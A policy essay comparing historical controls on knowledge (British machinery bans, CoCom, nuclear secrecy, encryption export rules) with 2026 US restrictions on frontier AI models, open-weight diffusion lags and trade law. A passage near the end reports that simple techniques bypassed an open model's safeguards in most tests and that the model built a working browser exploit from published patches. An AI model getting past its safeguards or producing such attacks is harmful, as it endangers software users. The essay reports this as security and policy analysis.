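Developers have a much stronger claim to superior knowledge on some of these decisions than on others. They have tested their models and know which requests are dangerous, but they have no comparable expertise in whether Chinese law makes a 60 percent shareholder in a Singapore company a threat. Governments usually make such judgments about foreign states, and usually have to defend them in public. Developers also have a financial interest, because they profit when a rule also holds back a competitor.

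The US government now helps review Specialized Access and has asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. This gives American voters some indirect influence over who gets the strongest models. A power company in Jakarta that applies for Specialized Access now has to satisfy a foreign company and a foreign government, and Indonesian voters can't remove either one.

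## How did earlier controls on knowledge work, and what is different now?

Governments have tried for centuries to keep valuable knowledge from foreigners. Five well-documented attempts are Britain's bans on the emigration of artisans and the export of machines, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, American nuclear secrecy, the dispute over open university research, and the controls on encryption software. Officials applied each control at a different point, such as a port or a printing press, and that choice largely determined how the knowledge escaped.

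### Artisans and machines

In 1696 England banned the export of the frames used to knit silk stockings. An act of 1719 made it an offence to entice skilled workers abroad. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the acts that followed, which by 1786 covered equipment for textiles, metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather. According to an official notice in The Gazette, the ban also covered parts, models and plans of machines, and whoever sued an offender received half of any forfeit. Parliament let foreigners buy British cloth freely but tried to keep them from getting the machines or learning how to build them.

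Customs officers had to enforce the controls at the ports, and they relied partly on oaths. Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. Customs officers there asked whether he had sworn falsely to get out of England. Mearbeck replied with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, that the man who imposes an oath makes it, not the man who takes it for convenience. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

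Foreign governments recruited British workers openly. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between Britain and France, describes how France kept bringing over key workers and acquiring British machinery despite the act of 1719. In 1824 a House of Commons committee concluded that stopping a determined artisan from leaving was extremely difficult, if not impossible. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the committee also heard that the law had kept many artisans from returning to Britain, because they wrongly believed they had broken it by leaving.

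Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating that year but kept the ban on exporting machinery. A mechanic could now legally move to Belgium and build a spinning machine there, but could not take one with him. A speaker in the Commons said in 1825 that he was "at a loss to conceive" why the law should treat the two differently. As a compromise, the government let the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, license some exports case by case.

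In an August 1843 speech recorded in Hansard, William Gladstone, who later became prime minister, attacked what remained of the ban. He described how smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If customs officers seized a piece, it was worthless without the rest, so the owner could buy it back for a nominal sum and export it anyway. The law covered "old and clumsy" machines and missed valuable new ones. Licences also helped smugglers, because a merchant with permission to export a large order could send it in instalments, and officials could hardly tell whether each part belonged to the approved machinery.

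Gladstone wanted repeal, so he had reason to make the law sound hopeless, but customs officials had been saying the same since 1824. He also conceded that the ban once had some effect. When foreign manufacturers depended on smuggled British machines, they paid about 50 percent more for them than their British competitors did. Once Belgium had its own machine makers, the difference fell to 20 or 30 percent. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was a year of unusual speculation.

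He then estimated what Britain would give up by repealing the ban. After transport and import duties, foreigners would save 5 to 10 percent on a machine. Machinery made up at most 5 percent of the value of the goods it produced, so their goods would become only a quarter to a half of one percent cheaper. Parliament repealed the ban that month as part of a customs bill. According to Hansard, a speaker in the House of Lords said the ban was "absolutely impossible" to enforce, whatever people thought of the principle, and added that a committee had recommended repeal as early as 1825.

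Gladstone also disliked the Board of Trade's discretion. He thought a law should state a clear principle that applied to everyone, and noted that some applicants had felt it wise to appoint a "trusty friend" to manage their case. Companies could have made the same complaint in June 2026, when Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved Mythos 5 users at any time.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

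From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris called CoCom. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. Its members agreed unanimously on what to withhold from communist countries, and each government then applied the decision through its own licensing law. Members argued little about weapons and nuclear materials. Most disputes concerned industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

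Companies could ask for exceptions, and they usually got them. In 1977 members rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests. The United States had objected to 30 of those 31, yet American companies had filed 419 of the 1,087, largely because they led the world in computers. French officials suspected commercial motives. One complained that members blocked the sale of products they could not yet make, then dropped their objections once they could.

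The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) that the government should relax controls on most advanced products and concentrate instead on guarding the know-how needed to design and manufacture them. Buyers seldom learn how to make a product by buying it, and they learn far more when the supplier trains foreign engineers or builds them a complete factory. The board warned that know-how, once released, could "neither be taken back nor controlled". It still wanted controls on what it called keystone equipment, the one specialised machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line.

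Soviet spies stole a great deal of Western technology despite the embargo. In 1981 a KGB engineer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence 4,000 documents about the Soviet programme for stealing it. Weiss reports in *The Farewell Dossier* that the programme had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what it sought. Some of this came from official visits. One Soviet guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

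Even so, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser later wrote that the Soviet Union was 15 years behind the West in computers and microelectronics. Weiss attributes this lag partly to a lack of production know-how. Soviet managers had trouble turning laboratory results into products, and their factories were badly organised. Weiss isn't a neutral witness, because he helped write American export policy and proposed the operation in which the CIA fed the Soviets faulty technology. Still, his account supports the Defense Science Board's main point, since stolen documents and samples did not give the Soviet Union an industry that could match the West's.

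Machines alone could still make a difference. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union four enormous milling machines for cutting ship propellers (King's College London, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case*, 2014). CoCom rules prohibited exporting machines that moved along three or more independent axes. These had nine, but the company told the Japanese government it was exporting a two-axis model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The machines went to a factory in Leningrad, where they could make propellers for quieter submarines.

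Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Toshiba was not the only supplier. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported.

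CoCom's members dissolved it on March 31, 1994, because the Cold War had ended. Negotiations on a successor had begun a year earlier. In September 1995, 28 countries agreed on principles, and that December they became the Wassenaar Arrangement (Arms Control Association, *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, 1997).

### Nuclear secrets

Nuclear secrecy began as a private arrangement among scientists. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others in the United States withheld papers on nuclear fission from publication in 1940, before any law required it. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks that publishing the American results might have changed the German programme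 significantly. This is probably the best example of withheld knowledge making a difference, and it depended on very few people knowing the answer.

Congress replaced voluntary restraint with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. An early draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but its drafters found it hard to separate the two.

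Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data is "born classified", which means that the control applies to the information itself from the moment someone produces it, even if that person does not work for the government. On this reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home may not publish it.

The government tested this in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance or access to Restricted Data, as Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes. The government argued that facts from public sources could become secret again once someone put them together.

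In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He thought the article might save a medium-sized country from wasting time on ideas that did not work, and that the time could matter. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. Warren also argued that the information was hard to obtain, citing as evidence that only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test. That argument is weak, because the industrial requirements he described could explain the small number equally well.

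The magazine soon asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to reconsider, arguing that the bomb's three central concepts were already public. After newspapers published the secret, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

Restricted Data controls never ended. In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a large amount of nuclear information, and Secrecy News (2021) observes that nobody could reverse those disclosures, although her successors returned to older habits of secrecy. The law has also never been the only barrier to building a bomb, because a country that learns the design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments guard these materials separately, partly by offering help with civilian reactors to countries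 that accept inspections.

### University research

By the early 1980s, American officials worried that Soviet scientists were learning too much from open research. The arms export rules were one way to restrict that research. According to a history by the National Academies, these rules date from 1954 and covered both weapons and technology that "advances the state of the art" in an area of significant military use. In August 1982, the Pentagon's objections led researchers to withdraw more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it began.

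A panel of the National Academy of Sciences, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported a few weeks later. It agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. The panel wanted the government to classify the few projects that needed secrecy and leave nearly everything else open. It would have allowed limited restrictions on unclassified research only in a narrow grey area, where all four of these conditions held:

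- The technology was developing rapidly, and little time passed between a scientific discovery and its use.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other countries that had the information protected it equally well.

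Fable would easily have met the first two conditions. But the finding that led to the June order would have failed the fourth if a Chinese model could identify the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's tests indicated.

President Reagan largely adopted the panel's approach in September 1985 in directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The policy was to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (Reagan Library, 1985). If national security required control, the government was to classify the work.

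Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone in a dispute that began with the Defense Science Board's 1976 report. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole. This was probably the directive's exception for restrictions in existing statutes, since those include export law.

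In this case the knowledge spread because scientists published it and the government decided to let them. Today's export regulations keep the directive's policy through an exclusion for fundamental research. But the directive never protected industrial development whose results a company keeps to itself, and most frontier model work in the United States is now of that kind.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, US law treated most strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Like Britain's ban on machinery, the control applied at the border, but people could send software across it in seconds.

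Companies could generally export only weak encryption, with 40-bit keys. A bit is a zero or a one, so there are 2^40 such keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, used some 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. At the same speed, finding a 56-bit key would have taken up to 65,536 times as long, or about 26 years, and a 128-bit key would have been impractical to find.

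In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not restrict books, so volunteers abroad later bought a printed version of the code, scanned it and rebuilt the program. The State Department likewise let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the code printed in it.

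Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 after officials told him that he would need a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. A federal judge held that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and later that the licensing system was unconstitutional. Two of three appeal judges agreed in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it did. The case therefore never produced a final ruling on whether the government may license the publication of code.

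The Clinton administration relaxed controls on encryption exports in two steps. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and allowed exports of 56-bit encryption by companies that promised to develop ways for officials to recover keys. In January 2000 it let companies export most consumer products of any strength after a single review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government. Foreign competition, lost sales, the lawsuits and the code's existing availability abroad all contributed.

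Software continued to support the weak export versions of encryption after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers showed that many web servers still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. Some of the people at risk were Americans, whose security the controls had been meant to protect.

### Can the supplier take it back?

None of the five earlier controls could undo a transfer. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and executives resigned, but the milling machines stayed in Leningrad. Anthropic, by contrast, cut off every user's access to Fable within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter.

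A provider can cut off or degrade a hosted AI model after granting access to it, which sets it apart from machines and published information, but the same was already true of other services. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government programme. In October 2019 Adobe told customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts to comply with US sanctions, but reversed the decision after the US government gave it permission to continue. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate for everyone.

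| What the customer gets | What the customer keeps | What the supplier can do later |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | The machine | Refuse parts and servicing |
| Published code or model weights | A full copy | Nothing |
| Satellite images | Images already delivered | Refuse new ones |
| A GPS signal | A receiver | Degrade or deny the signal |
| A software subscription | Its own files, and sometimes an installed program | Close the account |
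| A hosted AI model | Answers already received | Close the account or withdraw the model |

Revocable access is therefore not new, but it makes controls easier to impose. Britain needed customs officers at every port, and CoCom needed the agreement of more than a dozen governments, while the Commerce Department needed one letter to one company. The restriction was also easy to undo. Access to Fable was restored in 19 days, whereas O'Leary could not have recalled her disclosures. Officials may well be more willing to try a restriction they can lift so easily, even on doubtful evidence.

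### Using something without learning how to make it

A customer who uses a hosted model learns very little about how to build one, just as someone who uses satellite images does not learn how to build a satellite. The Defense Science Board had said much the same about buying a jet engine.

A buyer can take apart a jet engine but not a hosted AI model. Weiss notes that the Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber and the British Nene jet engine, and that a copy of the Nene powered the MiG-15 fighter. Once Soviet engineers had the engine, they could study it without further access from Rolls-Royce. Distillation is the closest substitute for dismantling a hosted model, but it takes millions of exchanges with the model, which gives the supplier a chance to notice and stop it. This difference holds only as long as nobody steals or publishes the model's weights.

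China's draft of October 2026 follows the board's advice fairly closely, because it limits possession and know-how far more than use. The June order did the opposite of what the board had recommended. It cut off foreigners' use of two models but left the developer free to teach the same people about its other models.

### Checking nationality at each use

Earlier controls also depended on who people were. The British acts applied to British artisans, and access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance. In the 1990s, Netscape asked people to declare that they were eligible before they downloaded its strongest browser, but nobody checked again after the download. Lutnick's letter required a licence each time a foreign person used the model, so a user's legal right to ask it a question could change within a day.

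Military GPS comes closest to a precedent. The most precise signal is encrypted, and only the armed forces of the United States and approved allies receive the keys, which they have to renew. This is roughly a continuing control based on nationality, but it covers soldiers who have special equipment and whose governments have already identified them. Nobody seems to have tried anything similar before with a product for the general public.

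Restricting access to AI models by nationality is a new legal idea, but it has hardly existed as a working control. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from everyone, and within two weeks Commerce was instead approving employers for access to Mythos 5. Nationality controls could become practical if AI companies routinely collected passport details, and the verification programmes of late 2026 are a step in that direction.

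### A product that helps in every field

A stocking frame makes stockings, and a nine-axis milling machine makes propellers and other large metal shapes. GPS is useful to farmers, surveyors and airlines, but it gives them all the same information, their position and the time. A frontier model can help with work as varied as contracts, proteins and propellers, and some of that help goes toward new discoveries.

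The strongest precedent is the control of computers, which, like AI models, are useful in almost every field and help scientists make discoveries. In 1974 President Nixon approved rules that kept the largest computers from communist countries because they could perform calculations for nuclear weapons and code-breaking, according to Weiss, who led the study behind the rules. The same rules would have kept them from a Soviet weather service. Officials faced the problem that Commerce faced with Fable, and they set a limit on the computers' power, much like the later threshold of 10^26 operations.

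But a computer only sped up work that its user already knew how to do. A Soviet engineer could simulate a turbine on a Western machine only if she already had the equations and a program. A frontier model may be able to give an engineer both. If so, it does part of what an artisan did in 1800 when he brought a skill to people who lacked it. This is probably the most important difference, but it is one of degree, and its size depends on how much better the restricted model is than the available alternatives.

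The harm from losing access to a technology depends on how much it contributes to production. Gladstone could treat the ban on machinery as trivial because machines accounted for so little of the cost of cloth. Similarly, if a model saved an engineer 5 percent of her working time, losing it would be little more than a nuisance. But if it did half her work and her competitors abroad still had it, losing it would hurt her far more than paying 50 percent extra for a smuggled machine hurt a Belgian spinner.

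### Do published weights behave like published encryption code?

None of these differences applies to a model whose weights are public. Moonshot can't withdraw Kimi K3 from the people who have downloaded it, check their nationality, or stop them from taking it apart. K3 is much like PGP in that anyone can copy it at almost no cost and that American export law exempts it because its developer has published it.

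Unlike PGP, which ran on an ordinary home computer, K3 needs specialized hardware. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 18 of them, and processing a user's questions takes more memory still. A student in Minsk can download the file in an evening or two and still be unable to run it. Nuclear secrecy is a closer parallel, because building a bomb required uranium as well as a design. A government that controls chips keeps some influence over a published model, whereas it had none over a published encryption program.

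The other problem was that the best encryption methods were already public. Mathematicians in many countries had studied them for years, and American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors who could use them freely. The controls withheld a convenient product from people who could make their own. The strongest AI models are still closed, and their developers keep much of the method secret, so a control on Fable withholds something that foreigners can't look up. But this is still very different from Szilard's situation, in which a handful of people knew a single measurement. By July 2026, a month after the American order, the third-best model in the world by one ranking was a Chinese one that anybody could download.

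## How long can a restricted capability be kept from others?

The best American models had reached Kimi K3's level about three months before Moonshot released it in July 2026. An access control can keep a capability from foreigners only for as long as gaps like this last.

Researchers often measure the diffusion lag by how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Foreign customers may get a similar capability sooner through another company's API. Open weights are still the better measure, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

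### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. The calculation uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

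This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. On October 16, the research organisation Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), matched the score that the best closed models had reached that much earlier. The score comes from a cybersecurity version of Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks.

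For the general index, Epoch AI takes the best open model available on each date and finds the last time the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months from January to May 2026. Under a rule requiring the open model to score strictly higher, the average would have been six months.

The three-month and six-month figures also describe different models. K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public when Epoch published its cybersecurity estimate. Raschka counts only from when the public can use a closed model, which leaves out the two months when only selected organisations had Mythos Preview.

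The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch suspects that open developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests.

All these estimates probably understate the true gap, because companies do not release everything they have. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch says that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. Open developers also have unreleased models, but an unreleased model lengthens the lag only if it is at the frontier.

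The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability directly. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer long simulations than short tasks.

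Claude Mythos 5 was one of the two models that the US government restricted in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 performed about equally on three new hacking simulations, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners on June 9, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days later. If the US order had stayed in force, it could have kept that level of hacking ability from foreigners for about five months. The delay might have been a little longer if Moonshot had learned from the restricted models' outputs, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

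These lags apply to people with a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises its 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. That delay is more relevant to the student in Minsk who cannot run K3.

### How much weaker is a model that is months behind?

If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *t* months ahead has 2^(*t*/*d*) times the capability of its follower. The usual measure of capability for this purpose is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Time horizons doubled every four months in METR's earlier results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*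 (2026).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, fitted its own trend to METR's data and found a slower doubling time for closed models, 5.5 months. It gives one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, a time horizon of about 12 hours. The last column of the table gives the time horizon of a model that trails such a leader.

| Lag | Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Trailing model's horizon |
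|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 1.7 times | 7.1 hours |
| 6.5 months | 4 months | 3.1 times | 3.9 hours |
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 1.5 times | 8.2 hours |
| 6.5 months | 5.5 months | 2.3 times | 5.3 hours |

For a job that takes a person half a day, a three-month lag is an inconvenience, but a lag of six and a half months can mean that someone has to split the job into pieces and check each one.

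The ratios are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If *d* is 4 months, changing it by 10 percent would put the first ratio between 1.6 and 1.8.

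However, equal ratios of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the distortion lies between 2 and 30 minutes, so it affects comparisons of old models more than those in the table. A larger limitation is that time horizons mostly reflect work that a computer can check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

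The formula also assumes that leaders and followers improve at the same speed. Mozilla estimates that horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the current lag of 4.4 months in Mozilla's estimates would disappear in about eleven months. That extrapolation is unreliable, because Epoch's estimate of the average lag grew slightly over the same years, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026.

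### What shortens and lengthens the lag?

Rivals close part of the gap by making the same discoveries themselves. A new model shows every other developer that something is possible, which saves them from spending money on a dead end. Published papers supply methods, and open weights supply a starting point, as Alibaba's Qwen did for the Singaporean model built on it. Researchers who change jobs bring know-how that papers leave out. About 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China (Sun, 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*), so Chinese companies have many people abroad to recruit. Distillation also helps, though how much is still unclear.

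Some companies also evade the rules, usually by acting through someone who is allowed to buy. Sun cites a $160 million chip-smuggling network that US authorities broke up in December 2025 and a $2.5 billion case that prosecutors announced in March 2026.

A ban on using a model has a direct effect on only one of these routes, distillation. It doesn't stop rivals from reading papers, hiring researchers or using the open weights they already have.

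Scarce chips slow rivals. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A developer with fewer chips can try fewer ideas and has less computing power left to serve customers. Secrecy also slows rivals. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so a rival who downloads the weights does not get the know-how behind the model.

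### Do controls slow rivals or spur them?

The longest test so far is the chip control that the United States has applied to China since October 2022. Supporters of the control can point to the imbalance in computing power between the two countries. Sun, a critic, accepts that such controls have raised Chinese companies' costs, slowed some transfers of capability and preserved part of the American lead.

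Critics of the controls point to China's response. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the controls had prompted a "whole-of-nation effort" to build a nearly complete domestic chip industry. Local governments pay companies to take part. Sun reports that a development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it does not. After the refund, a company pays 60 yuan for every 100 it spends on computing with Chinese chips and 70 for every 100 with foreign ones, so Chinese chips save it money even if they cost up to about 16 percent more for the same work.

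Sun argues that American controls make this system stronger. When foreign chips become scarce, companies depend more on subsidised Chinese ones, so they have more reason to do what the government wants. They then look for capability wherever they can find it, including by distilling American models. Washington responds with tighter controls, and the cycle repeats. Sun was answering a proposal by the lawyer Joe Khawam for escalating sanctions on companies that distil American models.

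The argument is persuasive about incentives, but it does not show that Chinese AI is better than it would have been without the controls. A company that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted might depend less on Beijing and still build a stronger model. Sun also concedes that the cycle holds only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models. Sun thinks they still are, citing the analyst Lennart Heim's point that training one frontier model takes only a fraction of a country's computing power. If Heim is right, a chip shortage would limit how many models China can train and how many customers it can serve before it limited the quality of China's best model.

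The measured lag does not clearly favour either side. After four years of chip controls it has still not grown to years, and AISI found that it shrank in hacking. But nobody can observe what the lag would have been without the controls. It is quite possible that they slow China now and make it more self-sufficient later. If so, a government that cares mainly about the next two years should weigh them differently from one that cares about the next twenty.

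Jamison (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an American Enterprise Institute article that argues for openness. Jamison accepts that export restrictions can work "for a while" but argues that the new suppliers they encourage tend to stay. AI models improve with use, because customers supply feedback and other companies build products around them. Blocking foreign customers therefore gives rivals the users they need to catch up. Jamison would still deny advanced AI to adversaries and restrict capabilities with clear military uses.

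That seems a stronger objection to bans on using models than to controls on chips. A Chinese company without chips has to wait years for a domestic industry to replace them. An Indonesian bank that loses access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one the same day, and Chinese developers lose only the chance to distil the American model. But Jamison overstates how close China already was, suggesting that a Chinese model released in June, apparently GLM-5.2, might match Mythos at hacking. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

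### Can anyone control published weights?

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in late June that restricting Mythos had become pointless. AISI's tests suggest that this was premature, because the best open model they covered was then about level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after a delay to finish safety work. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the report's tests.

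Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, since the largest open models cannot run without them. Limits on buying or renting chips can stop a hostile group from running thousands of copies, but are much less useful against someone who needs only one. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 build a working attack on the Firefox browser with about $1,000 of computing power.

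Governments can also act before a model is published. When the developer is Chinese, Washington can do little except make distillation harder and restrict the chips used for training. Beijing could do far more, because its draft catalogue would require a licence, though an automatic one, for each major open release. According to Mozilla, Washington also debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban would restrict American companies that use the models lawfully, while attackers abroad would keep their copies.

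People also disagree about how much harm open release does. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert thought attacks would have increased, but by speeding up an existing trend. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures later that month, Lambert largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert's best point is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

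### When is a delay of months worth having?

A delay helps most when people can use it to remove the danger permanently. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the repair, it no longer matters who downloads a model that could have found it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders between four and five months to use it before GLM-5.3 arrived. They found so many flaws that making everyone else wait was probably justified.

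Finding flaws is not enough, though, because repairs take time to reach users' computers. Ament and colleagues' attack exploited this delay. GLM-5.3 analyzed repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped, identified the flaws in the old version, and produced attacks on six releases. A browser that updates itself can install a repair within days or weeks. A water pump's controller may run the same software for a decade, so its owner gains little from five months' warning unless someone replaces the controller or disconnects it from the internet.

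The same delay of months helps less against a danger that nobody can fix. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, governments might use the time to improve the screening of laboratory orders, but no equivalent of a software patch would make people immune before an open model could offer the same help. In military competition, a lasting lead is what counts. A country that is always three to six months ahead in hacking has a real advantage, but it has to maintain that lead through its own research.

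A delay can also do harm if it takes the tool away from defenders, as the June order did when it cut off the organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

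## What do limits on access do to trade?

A company in Mumbai that pays an American developer for API access imports a service, much as it would by hiring an American accountant. An access control stops that trade. Lost sales are the most visible effect, but a larger one may come from foreign buyers who still have access and start planning for losing it.

### World trade law mostly protects sellers

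The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on services. According to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, it covers all services except those that governments supply non-commercially, such as central banking. API access fits its category of cross-border supply, in which the service crosses the border and neither buyer nor seller has to travel. Soprana concluded in a 2022 thesis that GATS applies to AI policies that affect trade in services.

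It is harder to say what kind of service a model provides. Zhang (2015), in *Covered or Not Covered*, explains that GATS does not define a service and that WTO members need not use any particular classification when they promise to open their markets. If a model drafts a contract for a customer in Indonesia, the provider may be selling a computer service or a legal one. The difference matters if Indonesia has promised to open its market to computer services but not legal services.

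*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, says it is unresolved whether generative AI is a good or a service. The classification matters when a government restricts exports, because WTO rules on goods prohibit most export bans and quotas, subject to exceptions. GATS, which covers services, has no such general prohibition, and *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services* finds that it leaves "particularly broad scope" for governments to intervene in exports. An answer sent over the internet looks like a service, while weights on a disk look more like a good, and downloaded weights could be either. Trade law may therefore give more protection to a customer who buys a copy of a model than to one who buys its answers.

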